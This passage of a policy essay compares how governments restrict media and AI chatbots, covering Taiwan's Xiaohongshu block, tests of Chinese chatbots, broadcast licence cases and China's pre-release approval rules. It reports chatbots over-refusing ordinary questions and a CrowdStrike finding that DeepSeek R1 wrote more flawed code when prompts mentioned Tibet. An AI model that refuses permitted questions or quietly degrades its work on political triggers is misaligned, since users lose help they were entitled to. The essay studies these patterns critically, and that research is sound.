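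Whether substitutes undermine a block depends on what they carry. Ukrainians who left VKontakte could use Facebook, which the Russian state did not control. After YouTube removed Russian state channels worldwide in 2022, users moved to other channels with similar views, and engagement there rose, according to *Information control on YouTube during Russia's invasion of Ukraine*, which analysed over 12 million comments. The EU's ban on the Russian outlets RT and Sputnik was more effective. *Censorship in Democracy* (2026) compares Twitter users in EU and non-EU countries and finds that pro-Russian output fell by 13.6 per cent among EU users relative to non-EU users, and that alternative suppliers did not increase their output. But a survey experiment in the same paper suggests that such bans may weaken the democratic norms they are meant to protect.

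The one-sided discussion that Dek and colleagues found should appear wherever a block drives casual users off a social network and leaves the committed ones to talk among themselves. A chatbot talks with each user separately, so blocking it would not leave behind a community of users who reinforce each other's views.

### Taiwan's block on Xiaohongshu

Taiwan used fraud law to block Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English), a Chinese app for sharing pictures and shopping advice with more than three million users in Taiwan. On 4 December 2025 the interior ministry restricted access to it for one year under Article 42 of the country's anti-fraud act, citing 1,706 fraud cases. A minister can justify such a block without calling anything propaganda, and the order applies to the company's conduct, not its ownership. It could still be a source rule in practice, depending on how the government treats other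 platforms.

According to Meta's advertising data, Facebook had 17.3 million users in Taiwan, nearly six times as many as Xiaohongshu. To match Xiaohongshu's rate of fraud per user, Facebook would need about 9,800 cases over the same period. SETN's *小紅書要解禁了？*, a Taiwanese broadcaster's report on the approaching deadline, notes that other platforms also have many fraud cases. The government answers that the companies behave differently. According to SETN's *中國國台辦嗆禁小紅書「數據自編自導」* (2026), Liang Wen-chieh, deputy head of the council that handles relations with China, said the main reason for the block was that Xiaohongshu had not appointed a legal agent or opened an office in Taiwan, so the police had nobody to contact. This is the best argument that the block was necessary, because milder measures such as fines and removal orders have little effect on a company that does not answer letters.

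The ministry says the block worked. Comparing the 11 months before and after, it reported that fraud cases involving Xiaohongshu fell by 77.2 per cent and losses by 71.5 per cent, from more than NT$125 million to just over NT$35 million, according to New Vision's *Taiwan blocks Chinese app Xiaohongshu indefinitely over fraud* (2026). Officials had given different figures in August, when Liang announced falls of 72 per cent in cases and about 66 per cent in losses, and the interior minister, Liu Shyh-fang, put them at 80 and 55 per cent. All of these figures count only fraud involving Xiaohongshu. They would fall just as far if swindlers followed their victims to another app, so they do not show that fewer people in Taiwan lost money. They do fit the Ukrainian pattern, in which most users drifted away and a minority kept finding a way in.

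The block was due to expire on 3 December 2026. SETN's *中國小紅書遭封鎖後詐騙數下降80%* (2026) reported that in August Liu was talking about extending it for another year. On 30 November the ministry extended it indefinitely. It again complained that the company had ignored its notices, appointed no representative and not completed its tax registration. It also gave a reason that has little to do with fraud, saying that the app had failed all 15 indicators in a national security and cybersecurity inspection.

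The constitutional objections concern whether the block is necessary, as Article 23 requires. Opposition politicians called the order censorship. Three million people lost a lawful service because of fraud that affected a small number of them, and the ministry issued the order without first going to a judge. As the block neared its deadline, the government had not published the conditions for lifting it, and SETN reported that this raised questions about why lawful users still had to put up with it. The indefinite extension strengthens this objection. Appointing a legal agent was once the obvious way to get the block lifted, but a company that did so now would not know whether it also had to pass the security inspection.

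Radio Free Asia's *小红书”被台湾封禁* (2026) describes Xiaohongshu as a platform that linked young people on both sides of the strait, and names information manipulation as one of the risks in dispute. A second case is more openly political. In August 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan blocks China-run youth platform over legal violations, data risks* (2026), Taiwan blocked a Chinese platform that advertised study and jobs in China to young Taiwanese, citing legal violations and risks to personal data. Data protection may well have been the reason, but a government that wanted to stop China from courting its young people could cite the same risks, and an outsider would need the evidence behind the order to tell the difference.

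### How Taiwan and Estonia tested Chinese chatbots

Taiwan has inspected Chinese chatbots in much the same way. In November 2025 the National Security Bureau, working with police and Justice Ministry investigators, published test results for five of them: DeepSeek, ByteDance's Doubao, Baidu's Yiyan, Alibaba's Tongyi and Tencent's Yuanbao.

For security, the inspectors checked each app against 15 indicators from a government standard for mobile software, including the permissions an app demands and where it sends data. Tongyi violated 11, Doubao and Yuanbao 10 each, Yiyan nine and DeepSeek eight. All five asked for the user's location, collected screenshots and made users accept unreasonable privacy terms. Another inspector repeating these checks on the same version of an app should get the same results.

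The bureau used ten indicators of its own to assess political content. It reported that some answers followed Beijing's line, such as that Taiwan is not a country or that China's central government governs it. It also found that the models avoided the 1989 Tiananmen massacre and words such as "democracy" and "human rights", and that they would readily write smears and, in some circumstances, code for attacking computers.

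The examples are believable, but the method behind them is much weaker than the security test's. The bureau quoted answers without saying how often each kind appeared, and it did not publish its questions or compare the five Chinese models with ChatGPT or another non-Chinese model. That comparison matters because the Oversight Board and Greene and Shapiro both found refusals or slanted replies in American models too. The bureau is also an interested party, since it serves one side of the dispute over Taiwan's status.

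Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service has also published a test of DeepSeek, and reported that the model left out important facts and inserted Chinese official positions into its answers. Estonia has less at stake in Taiwan's status than Taiwan does, so its findings add some support to the Taiwanese ones. But Estonia also regards China as a security concern, and neither test replaces one that outsiders can repeat. Such a test would publish its questions, ask each of them many times in several languages, and put the same questions to models from other countries.

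The data security and political halves of Taiwan's inspection support different rules. An app that collects screenshots and sends data to China poses a risk unrelated to opinion, and a government can address it with a source rule or a data protection order. The political half is a poor ground for blocking because Taiwanese citizens may lawfully argue that Taiwan is part of China. Blocking a chatbot for making that argument would restrict an opinion that is legal when a person states it. The bureau only advised the public not to download the apps.

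### What a block on an app leaves running

Golovchenko's three conditions suggest that casual use would fall if a government blocked a Chinese chatbot. A VPN makes each visit slower, ChatGPT and Gemini are close substitutes, and DeepSeek has been famous since January 2025. Taiwan or Ukraine could probably cut the number of people who open the DeepSeek app by more than half without punishing anyone.

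But DeepSeek also publishes its weights, and a block on the app does not reach downloaded copies. The largest versions need expensive servers, but small ones run on a laptop. Friction worked against VKontakte because users faced it at every visit, whereas a programmer who needs a VPN to download a model needs it only once. Often the VPN is unnecessary, since other companies host copies. Within weeks of DeepSeek releasing its R1 model in January 2025, Microsoft and Amazon were offering it from their own data centres. A Taiwanese firm could build a customer service bot on such a copy, and its customers would have no reason to suspect that a Chinese model was writing the replies.

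Running a copy of the model locally avoids some of the harms that the block was meant to prevent. A model running on a computer in Taipei sends nothing to China unless the software around it does, so most of the 15 security indicators no longer apply. The copy keeps the refusals learned in post-training, but a new holder can train them away. The American company Perplexity did this in February 2025, when it released a version of R1 retrained to answer questions on subjects censored in China. A source rule against every model of Chinese origin would ban that version too, although it no longer has those refusals.

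Some security risk does remain in the weights. The American security company CrowdStrike tested the R1 weights and reported in November 2025 that 19 per cent of the code the model wrote for ordinary requests had serious flaws. The figure rose to 27 per cent when the request mentioned Tibet. CrowdStrike suspected that the increase was an accidental side effect of political training, not sabotage. Blocking the app would not address this risk either.

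To reach the copies, a government would have to order foreign hosting sites to remove the files, forbid companies to build on them, or punish people for having them. Punishing possession would be like punishing someone for owning a newspaper from an enemy country, and it would most hurt the researchers who find out what the models do. Blocking the app is the easiest measure to defend but also the most limited, because it addresses the data risk for ordinary users and leaves the model itself in circulation.

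### Bans on government use

Many governments have adopted a narrower source rule, banning foreign models only from their own offices. Taiwan barred public agencies from using DeepSeek in early 2025, within weeks of R1's release. Its rules on products that endanger information security also cover public schools, state-owned companies and operators of critical infrastructure.

A ban on government use is much easier to justify than a public one. The state is choosing its employees' work tools, and a civil servant can still use DeepSeek at home on her own phone. The ban also addresses a specific danger. An official who pastes a draft defence contract into a chatbot sends it to the company that runs the chatbot, and Chinese law can compel a Chinese company to help the intelligence services. The government doesn't have to judge whether the model's opinions are acceptable. It can enforce the rule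 through its own purchasing and networks, so the ban can cover downloaded weights as well as apps, which a public block cannot do. It can also lift the ban with a single circular.

A ban in government offices is milder than a public ban and already removes the risk to state secrets. The case for a public ban therefore rests on protecting users' privacy and limiting the influence of slanted answers. A warning or a data protection order may be enough to protect privacy, and the evidence that slanted answers do harm is thin.

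Bill 13505, on hostile software, failed in Ukraine's parliament on 30 June 2026, but the president could still act under the Law on Sanctions without a parliamentary vote. He could name a foreign AI company in a decree and have internet providers block its service, as Poroshenko did with VKontakte. The decree would not affect copies of the company's model already in the country.

Even a ban limited to the public sector can be too broad. At a public university, a ban on "government use" also covers a political scientist who studies Chinese censorship and a student comparing how two models describe the same war. Neither handles state secrets, and for them the rule does restrict the freedom to seek information. An exemption for research on a separate computer would have almost no downside, and Taiwan's inspectors needed something similar to run their tests.

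## Withdrawing broadcasting licences, and approving models before release

States use blocks and purchasing bans against companies they can barely reach in any other way. When a company operates inside the country, the state can require a licence, which is official permission to do something the law otherwise forbids. Licences usually come with conditions. A television licence may set the language of the programmes, require balanced news or forbid calls to violence. It lasts a set number of years, after which the holder has to reapply.

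A licence gives a government more leverage than a block. Once Ukraine had blocked VKontakte, it had little left to threaten the company with. A licensed broadcaster has studios, staff and advertising contracts that lose most of their value when the licence ends, so it has reason to obey a warning letter or even an unwritten hint. The regulator can also fine it, add a condition or delay its renewal. Courts never review much of this pressure, because when an editor drops a guest to protect next year's renewal, there is no official decision to challenge.

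### Ukraine's three news channels and Taiwan's CTi

On 2 February 2021 President Volodymyr Zelensky signed a decree that took three Ukrainian news channels (112 Ukraina, NewsOne and ZIK) off the air that night. The decree put into force a decision of the National Security and Defence Council to impose five-year sanctions on the channels' owner, the member of parliament Taras Kozak, and on eight companies. Like the VKontakte decree, it relied on the Law on Sanctions.

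Under the broadcasting law of the time, the regulator had to ask a court to cancel a licence, and the channel could defend itself there first. The decree bypassed this process. Officials said that the channels relied on Russian money, including the proceeds of coal from the parts of eastern Ukraine that Russia's proxies held, but they did not publish the evidence with the decree. The Law on Sanctions mainly targets foreigners and covers Ukrainians only in limited cases, such as involvement in terrorism, so the decree depended on the claim about coal for its legal basis as well as its justification.

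Kozak, who owned the channels, had ties to Moscow through his close associate Viktor Medvedchuk, a politician whose daughter is Vladimir Putin's goddaughter. Zelensky also stood to gain politically from closing the channels, because Kozak's party was the second largest in parliament and some polls that winter put it ahead of his own. The American embassy supported the decision. A spokesman for the EU warned that the fight against disinformation should not come at the expense of media freedom, and UN human rights monitors criticised the lack of a reasoned justification from an independent body.

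The channels sued in the Supreme Court but remained off the air. Their journalists launched a replacement later that month, but distributors dropped it about an hour after it started. Prosecutors charged Kozak and Medvedchuk with treason in May 2021, and in September 2022 Ukraine handed Medvedchuk to Russia in a prisoner exchange. Those events make the suspicion of the owner more credible, but they came after the decree and do not show whether the state needed to close three newsrooms when it might have forced a sale.

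Taiwan followed its ordinary procedure with CTi News, a cable channel. On 18 November 2020 the National Communications Commission, the media regulator, refused to renew the channel's licence, which was due to expire on 11 December. It had never refused to renew a news channel's licence before. CTi belongs to the group of Tsai Eng-meng, whose food business earns much of its money in China, and critics accused the channel of following Beijing's line. The commission instead cited a long record of fines, weak internal checks on accuracy, and interference by Tsai in the newsroom. It held a public hearing, at which Tsai appeared.

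The courts refused to suspend the decision while CTi challenged it, so the channel left cable television and moved to YouTube. In May 2023 the Taipei High Administrative Court revoked the decision and ordered the commission to make a new one, and the commission appealed. By then CTi had been off cable for nearly two and a half years, and a public broadcaster had taken over its old place, channel 52.

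Refusing to renew a licence draws less attention than revoking it, because the licence simply expires. It also lets small penalties add up to the loss of a licence. Hungary's media council did this to Klubrádió, a Budapest station often critical of the government. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the station won a frequency in 2014 for seven years, with the right to request five more, and the council refused the extension in September 2020. Hungarian law automatically barred renewal after a repeated infringement, even a minor one. In February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) ruled that Hungary had broken EU law, because states must allocate frequencies by objective, transparent, non-discriminatory and proportionate criteria. The judgment does not bind Taiwan, but it is relevant to any refusal based on accumulated fines, where someone has to assess how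 serious each infringement was.

### Russian channels and the tests of the European courts

Most of the Baltic states' measures concerned channels from Russia. On 1 March 2022, the EU banned RT and Sputnik from cable, satellite, internet platforms and apps. Israel has since passed a law that lets ministers close foreign broadcasters. European courts have ruled on three measures in this field, each a different kind of order.

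In *Baltic Media Alliance* (2019), the Court of Justice considered a Lithuanian order that required distributors to carry the channel NTV Mir Lithuania only in paid packages for 12 months. The Lithuanian regulator issued the order after the channel broadcast a programme that the regulator considered an incitement to hatred against the Baltic states. The company behind the channel had a British licence, and EU rules limited what Lithuania could do to a channel from another member state. The court found that the order only regulated how viewers received the channel and did not prevent its retransmission as such. Because Lithuania had chosen this milder measure, it did not have to meet the stricter conditions that EU law set for a suspension, such as repeated serious breaches and prior notice to the European Commission.

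In 2012, Moldova's broadcasting regulator revoked the licence of NIT, a national channel that supported the Communist opposition, for persistently one-sided news. In *NIT v. Moldova* (2022), the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights held, by 14 votes to 3, that this did not violate Article 10. It accepted that a state may require balance within one broadcaster's news as well as variety among broadcasters. Because revocation is the heaviest penalty, the Court examined the safeguards closely. It found that the regulator was independent enough, that NIT could attend its meetings and respond, that a series of lighter sanctions had come first, and that the courts had reviewed the decision. NIT could also publish online and apply for a new licence after a year.

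In *RT France* (2022), the EU's General Court upheld the ban on RT's French channel. After examining broadcasts from the first days of the war, the court found that the EU had concrete, precise and consistent evidence that the Russian leadership controlled the channel and that the channel had actively supported the invasion. It held that the ban left the core of free expression intact because it was temporary and reversible, and because RT France could still do interviews and research in the EU and sell its programmes outside it. It also found that milder measures, such as a warning banner, would not have worked as well on a round-the-clock news channel. The EU had not given RT France a hearing before imposing the ban, which the court excused because of the urgency.

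Latvia went further than the EU. On 7 March 2022 its regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council (NEPLP), removed 18 channels of the Russian holding Gazprom-Media from the list that Latvian cable companies could carry. None of them showed news. They showed comedy, films, sport, music and children's programmes, according to Bondarev (2026), in *Supreme Court confirms broad powers of media regulator*. NEPLP removed them because Gazprom-Media belonged to Gazprombank, which the United States had sanctioned. The EU had not sanctioned the bank because member states were still paying for Russian gas, as bb.lv's *NEPLP against Russian TV channels* (2026) explains. The ban was to last until the US Treasury lifted its sanctions.

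A company registered in Jūrmala held the Latvian rights to five of the channels and sued over the March ban. While the case was under way, parliament amended the law to allow bans on channels from countries that threaten another country's territorial integrity, and in June 2022 the regulator barred the remaining 80 Russian-registered channels, as Interfax-Ukraine reported. Two courts agreed with the company that the law, as it stood in March, had listed the grounds for a ban and that American sanctions were not among them. The regulator appealed, and the Supreme Court of Latvia overturned the ruling against it in a judgment of 26 March 2026, *Nacionālās elektronisko plašsaziņas līdzekļu padomes tiesības*. The court held that when a neighbouring state starts a war, the regulator may act under its general duty to protect the information space before parliament has written a detailed rule. But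 the regulator must weigh with special care whether the restriction is proportionate, and a court must check that it did.

bb.lv called this a historic win for the regulator, but the case went back to the regional court, which still has to examine proportionality. The reasoning matters beyond it. Parliament had written down the grounds on which the regulator could ban a channel, and in an emergency the list turned out not to be complete.

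### TV Rain

The Latvian regulator decided to license TV Rain (Dozhd in Russian) on the same day in June 2022 that it barred the last Russian-registered channels. TV Rain was an independent Russian channel that had opposed the Kremlin and gone into exile after Russia passed its wartime censorship laws. The rule against Russian channels did not apply to it because it was registered in Latvia and no Russian state body controlled it. TV Rain held its licence for six months, until the regulator withdrew it because of what the channel had broadcast.

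NEPLP's *On the cancellation of broadcast permit No. AA-180/1* (2022) sets out the record:

- On 10 November the regulator fined the channel €4,000 because it had not provided a Latvian language track, despite letters in July and August. One of the arguments was that Latvian speakers would miss announcements in a crisis.
- On 1 December it fined the channel €10,000 for a map that showed Crimea as Russian and for calling the Russian armed forces "our army".
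- The same day, a presenter, Alexey Korostelev, asked viewers for accounts of how Russia treated its mobilised soldiers, and said he hoped the channel had helped many of them "with equipment and basic necessities".
- On 5 December Latvia's State Security Service wrote to the regulator that such content threatened national security.
- On 6 December the regulator cancelled the licence, and two days later broadcasting had to stop. An appeal did not suspend the decision.

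By then TV Rain had dismissed Korostelev, who said others had taken his words out of context, according to Meduza's *TV Rain vows to appeal Latvian broadcast license revocation* (2023). The regulator answered that the threat came from the channel as a whole, which it believed did not understand what it had done wrong. It also cited a tweet by the channel's owner about the misery of "our mobilised guys" as evidence that the company threatened national security. It cancelled the licence without first hearing from the channel because, it said, any delay would endanger national security. The regulator also asked YouTube to make the channel unavailable in Latvia.

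The regulator had grounds for withdrawing the licence, because TV Rain had accepted its conditions and then ignored one of them for months. Collecting supplies for an army fighting an illegal war would also be a crime under Latvian law. The regulator's chairman, Ivars Āboliņš, said that no other exiled outlet had broken the law since arriving in Latvia, which suggests that the country had not turned against exiled journalists in general.

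But the evidence for such a collection was one sentence by one presenter, who in the same passage asked viewers for testimony about conditions in the army. Such reporting damages the Kremlin, which does not want Russians to know how it treats its conscripts. The map was also weak evidence. When the regulator issued the fine of 1 December, it took into account that the map was a mistake, yet in its announcement five days later it called the violations deliberate.

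The decision to revoke TV Rain's licence looks weak when compared with the European judgments. RT France lost its case because the Russian leadership controlled it, and nobody claimed this about TV Rain. NIT lost its licence after years of lighter penalties, whereas TV Rain lost its own 26 days after its first fine. Urgency excused the EU's failure to hear RT France, but it is hard to see similar urgency in TV Rain's case, because the channel had already sacked the presenter. A shorter suspension or an on-air correction would have been the obvious milder step.

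A Riga court nevertheless upheld the decision on 4 July 2023, finding that revocation was the most appropriate way to prevent a threat to national and public interests, according to the NEPLP. In July 2025 a regional court annulled it, likely because the regulator had relied mainly on one employee's statements, which the channel had since removed, according to the Latvian news agency LETA, cited in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Latvian court annuls decision to strip Dozhd of broadcast licence* (2025). Āboliņš promised to appeal. The Supreme Court accepted the appeal for preliminary review in August 2025 but had not formally opened proceedings by 17 April 2026, Bondarev reports.

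TV Rain did not wait for the courts. The Moscow Times (2025) reports that it moved to the Netherlands and obtained a Dutch licence in January 2023, which was possible because another EU state was willing to accept it. Latvia had called the channel's Latvian company a threat to national security, and on 24 November 2026 the Russian justice ministry added the same company to its list of "undesirable" organisations, according to the state news agency RIA Novosti.

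The Latvian rule penalised an opponent of Russia because it banned certain phrases, and Russian critics of the Russian army are among the people who talk about it most. A similar rule for chatbots would produce the same error more often. A woman in Riga whose nephew has been conscripted in Russia may write "our army" in her question, and a chatbot that repeats the phrase in its answer would break the rule.

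### China's approval of models before release

China requires chatbots to have their political answers approved before release, which no democracy yet does. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids content that incites subversion or separatism or harms the nation's image. Article 17 requires any service that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before the public can use it. Although this is formally a filing, in practice a company cannot launch until it has completed it.

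A broadcasting regulator judges programmes and not how editors were trained, but China's Measures also regulate how a model is trained. They cover the lawfulness of the training data and require companies to prevent illegal content by screening and by retraining their models. In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document that added pass marks. A model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of a set that it ought to answer. The second set includes questions on China's political system and history, so to pass, a model has to give acceptable answers on politics rather than avoid the subject altogether.

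Checks continue after launch. The regulator reported that during a campaign from April to July 2025, BaiChuan stopped using questionable data sources and other companies improved their filters for politically sensitive content. The number of approved services has grown quickly. The regulator counted 238 filings in 2024, and CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, puts the total at 611 services by November 2025, plus 306 apps.

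In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), the political scientists Pan and Xu measured how models from this system answer questions about Chinese politics. They drew 145 questions from events censored on social media, from Human Rights Watch reports, and from Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had individually blocked. They asked each question 100 times, with a few exceptions. They tested four Chinese models (BaiChuan, ChatGLM and Baidu's Ernie Bot from 2023, and DeepSeek from 2025) and five American ones (two versions of Meta's Llama 2, and OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o).

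When the questions were in Chinese, BaiChuan refused 60 per cent of them, DeepSeek about 36, Ernie Bot 32 and ChatGLM 10. The American models refused between 0 and 2.8 per cent. The Chinese models also wrote shorter answers, even when Pan and Xu excluded refusals.

The difference in error rates is less clear. Pan and Xu counted an answer as completely inaccurate if it missed the key facts, such as the arrest of the journalist Gao Yu. About 22 per cent of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, but BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8 per cent, did no worse than OpenAI's models, at 6 to 10 per cent. However, a model that refuses six questions in ten has fewer chances to get one wrong. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist. That could be due to censorship, or to the ordinary tendency of models to make things up when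 they have little information.

To find out whether regulation causes the refusals, Pan and Xu had to account for the effect of training data. Chinese censors have been deleting text for decades, so any model trained on Chinese websites will know less about protests and dissidents, even if its developer receives no orders. If training data were the only cause, a model should refuse much more in Chinese than in English, and American models should have the same trouble in Chinese. Pan and Xu therefore asked every model except Ernie Bot the questions in both languages. All of these models refused more often in Chinese, which fits the training data explanation, but the difference between languages within a model was much smaller than the difference between the Chinese and the American models.

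Two more comparisons support the same conclusion. On 30 less sensitive questions, the gap between Chinese and American models shrank, so the Chinese models' refusals were not a general weakness. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, was a version from before the Measures took effect. This second comparison rests on a single model, and Pan and Xu note that ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain its low refusal rate.

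The comparison of languages is good evidence that training data are not the only cause. It is weaker evidence for regulation, because it separates the effect of the question's language from the effect of the developer, and the developer's effect combines the law, the company's own caution and its choice of data. A Chinese company that removed sensitive pages in every language from its training data would produce the same small gap between languages. The Measures encourage such filtering, so regulation and training data are partly the same cause. Training data also affect American models. Osmonbekov (2026) reports that GPT-4o and Claude Opus gave answers friendlier to Beijing in Chinese than in English, and that a study in *Nature* found Chinese state media in training data.

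Pan and Xu call their study observational and do not claim to prove that the Measures caused the refusals. Their method counts phrases such as "I don't know" as refusals, so it would count some honest ignorance as censorship. But they tested the models through developer interfaces, so their results leave out controls in the consumer apps, where they saw whole conversations disappear. Three of the four Chinese models are now three years old, so the exact rates are a poor guide to today's products. Still, the gap between refusal rates of 10 to 60 per cent and less than 3 per cent is too large for any of these faults to explain.

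Some of the refused questions had nothing to do with politics. DeepSeek declined to give travel advice about one section of the Great Wall, possibly because an inscription on the rocks nearby praises Mao Zedong. Such over-blocking is to be expected when a company can lose its right to operate over a wrong answer but risks only annoying a user by refusing.

### Could approval stop at dangerous capabilities?

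Some people who would reject China's rules still want governments to approve frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, before release. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested to a US Senate committee that a new agency license models above a certain level of capability. The agency would check for dangerous skills, such as helping a novice make a pathogen or breaking into a protected network, and would not regulate political answers.

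There is a good argument that such a rule could stay narrow. An examiner can set a model a task, such as breaking into a test network, and see whether it succeeds. The result does not depend on what the model says about Taiwan or the defence minister. The link between speech and danger is also direct, as it is when someone publishes the position of an air defence battery. Regulators also have a reason to act early that they did not have with television, because they can take a channel off the air after its first bad programme, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

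The first objection to requiring approval before release is that it gives officials leverage over developers. A company that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars on a model loses money every week that it waits for permission, and officials can raise unrelated matters during that time without putting anything in writing. A television licence comes up for renewal every six or seven years, but a developer may release a new version every few months, so it would always have an application pending.

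The list of dangerous capabilities can also grow, most likely to include persuasion. The experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues give a government a legitimate reason to test for it, and OpenAI tracked persuasion as a risk category in its safety framework until 2025. But a persuasion test needs topics, and an examiner who has to decide which topics are dangerous is judging opinions again. Latvia's Gazprom-Media case is the closer precedent for a narrow rule expanding in this way, because the law listed grounds and the highest court let the regulator go beyond them in an emergency. China's Measures are not an example of this, because they covered opinions from the start.

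Approval would not be easy to defend under European law either. Article 10's allowance for licensing does not extend to chatbots, so a government would have to justify the whole scheme under the ordinary test. It could not rely on the old argument that frequencies are scarce, because one chatbot does not prevent another from operating.

A careful statute could remove some of the danger. It could define each capability by a measurable task, forbid examiners from asking about politics, and require the agency to publish its contacts with applicants. It could also set a deadline after which the company may release the model unless a judge extends the time. Extensions should be possible because the most dangerous model may take the longest to test, but a judge should grant them, not the agency.

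All of this depends on courts acting in time. TV Rain waited more than two and a half years for a judgment in its favour and CTi nearly as long, and both had to find other ways to reach their viewers. In that time a developer would have replaced its model several times, so a judgment that an agency had wrongly held up the first version would come too late for anyone who had wanted to use it.

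## Censorship orders, removal requests and informal pressure

A licence covers a whole outlet, but officials more often object to a single article, post or answer. They have three options. They can review an item before publication and forbid all or part of it. They can issue a binding order to remove it after publication, with a penalty for refusing. Or they can ask a company to remove it and leave the decision to the company, as Latvia's regulator did when it asked YouTube to make TV Rain unavailable in the country.

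People often call prior review, removal orders and government requests censorship, but they leave the author in different positions. A newspaper under prior review has to win in court before anyone reads the article. A removal order comes after the post has been up for some time, and it is a document that the author or the platform can appeal. A request may leave no document that the author ever sees, and the government can say that the company made the choice.

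### Israel's military censor

Israel still reviews news before publication under British regulations from 1945. Regulation 87 lets the censor prohibit anything that "in his opinion" would harm, or would be likely to harm, defence, public safety or public order. Regulation 97 lets him demand material in advance. The censor is an army officer whose unit belongs to military intelligence. The minister of defence appoints him, a power that once belonged to the British High Commissioner.

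Israel's Supreme Court, sitting as the High Court of Justice, narrowed the phrase "in his opinion" in *Schnitzer v. Chief Military Censor* (1989). Read literally, the phrase leaves a court very little to review. In 1988 the Tel Aviv newspaper *Ha-Ir* had submitted an article that criticised the outgoing head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence agency, and reported that he was about to leave. The censor rejected three versions and approved a fourth with 32 paragraphs removed. Concessions on both sides later reduced the number of disputed paragraphs to 18. The newspaper agreed not to describe the man, but the censor still argued that criticism of his performance would damage the Mossad's dealings with foreign agencies and its own agents, and that news of his departure would help enemies identify him.

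Justice Aharon Barak accepted that security must prevail when it directly conflicts with free speech, because a state that does not survive cannot protect anyone's rights. But he held that the censor may ban an item only if publication is nearly certain to do substantial and grave harm to security and no other measure would reduce the danger. One of his reasons was that a censor acts before any judge has seen the case. He wrote that punishment after publication "chills" speech, while a ban in advance "freezes" it. He also quoted a 1953 judgment's warning that a looser test, such as whether an article has a "bad tendency", would let the official's personal opinions influence the decision.

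The censor's lawyer accepted the near-certainty test and argued that the article met it. The judges found that the censor had not proved this and allowed the newspaper to publish.

The Israeli magazine +972 regularly asks the censor for figures. The 2024 figures come from the magazine's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship*. The 2025 figures come from its June 2026 report, which is available in French as Université populaire de Toulouse's *15 articles par jour*.

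| Year | Items submitted | Banned | Partly cut | Share banned or cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average, 2011–2023 | just under 12,000 | about 320 | about 2,300 | about 22% |
| 2024 | 20,770 | 1,635 | 6,265 | 38% |
| 2025 | 17,176 | 753 | 4,974 | 33% |

It is hard to believe that one submitted item in three would have been nearly certain to cause grave harm if published, but the figures are not enough to tell. Editors decide what to submit, so the share depends on their caution as well as the censor's. Israel was also at war with Iran for part of 2025, when many more reports than usual would have named missile sites. The censor is exempt from the freedom of information law and refuses to break the figures down by outlet or by reason.

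Readers can't tell when the censor has changed a story, because Israeli law forbids outlets to reveal it. In an example from Columbia Journalism Review, the Israeli site Walla reported in August 2025 that the prime minister's office in the Tel Aviv military headquarters was unusable and needed renovation, but didn't say why. An Iranian missile had presumably hit it.

According to the Committee to Protect Journalists' *Under the radar Israel steps up censorship and suppression of independent reporting* (2025), the censor may not ban a story merely because it would hurt the state's reputation. Haggai Matar, who runs the magazine +972, told the committee that the censor bans stories for that reason anyway. +972 cites reports that the chief censor, three months into the job, removed coverage of a home that the prime minister's son had bought abroad. It also says that Channel 14, a far-right television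 station, repeatedly published combat plans that security officials considered harmful, and that the authorities never punished it. +972 has an interest here, since it opposes the censor and is subject to him. Still, a censor applying Barak's test would be expected to allow the story about the home and act against Channel 14.

Israeli military censorship expands in wartime. In June 2026, as the fighting with Iran escalated, the army sent wider censorship instructions to journalists, including those at the German weekly *Die Zeit* (Gann, 2026, *Israels Armee verschickt neue Zensurvorgaben an Journalisten*).

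Politicians also press for more censorship than the censor can lawfully impose. In November 2026 the defence minister, Israel Katz, demanded that the public broadcaster Kan drop a report on the army's use of human shields in Gaza. According to The Times of Israel's *Defense minister seeks to censor Kan report* (2026), Katz said that the report would damage soldiers' good name and expose them to legal risks. The censor had probably cleared it already. Neither reason comes close to the near-certain harm to security that *Schnitzer* requires, and a court applying that test would have struck down a ban based on them. The test binds the censor, but it does not stop the minister who appoints him from contacting a broadcaster directly.

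### Removal orders in Taiwan and Ukraine

Taiwan's media regulator, the National Communications Commission, published a draft Digital Intermediary Services Act in June 2022, drawing on the EU's Digital Services Act. The draft would have let government agencies ask a court for an "information restriction order" requiring a platform to remove or restrict illegal content. While the court considered the request, the agency could have had the platform attach a warning to the disputed post.

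Opposition politicians, platforms and many users objected. A judge would have decided whether to remove a post, which is a stronger safeguard than most such laws offer. But ministries would have chosen which posts to take to court, and the warning would have appeared before any judge read the post. In an election campaign, a government warning on a rumour about a minister might have had most of the effect of removing it. The commission withdrew the draft the same year. Officials can still flag posts and accounts to platforms, as they did to Meta in November 2026, and the platforms can refuse to act.

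Ukraine's broadcasting council has had little success asking platforms to restrict particular posts. The country's media law lets it make such requests but sets no penalty for refusal. According to Banisar and Dvorovyi's *Legal Opinion on the Draft Law of Ukraine* (2025), Meta and Google's parent company, Alphabet, referred the council to their own terms of service, and Telegram never replied. The opinion, written for the Council of Europe at the request of a Ukrainian parliamentary committee, covers draft law 11321, which would turn such requests into orders. A separate bill, aimed mainly at Telegram, also contains removal duties.

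Draft law 11321 begins by giving citizens a right to "reliable, objective, timely and verified information". To secure that right, it requires anyone who passes on information to check first that it is authentic. Banisar and Dvorovyi point out that this duty has no exception for opinion or satire and applies even if the speaker neither intended nor caused harm. A man who tells his neighbours in a group chat that the power station has been hit would break the law unless he had checked. The European Court of Human Rights has accepted duties to verify for broadcasters and journalists, mainly where a story affects somebody's privacy or reputation, but never for the whole population.

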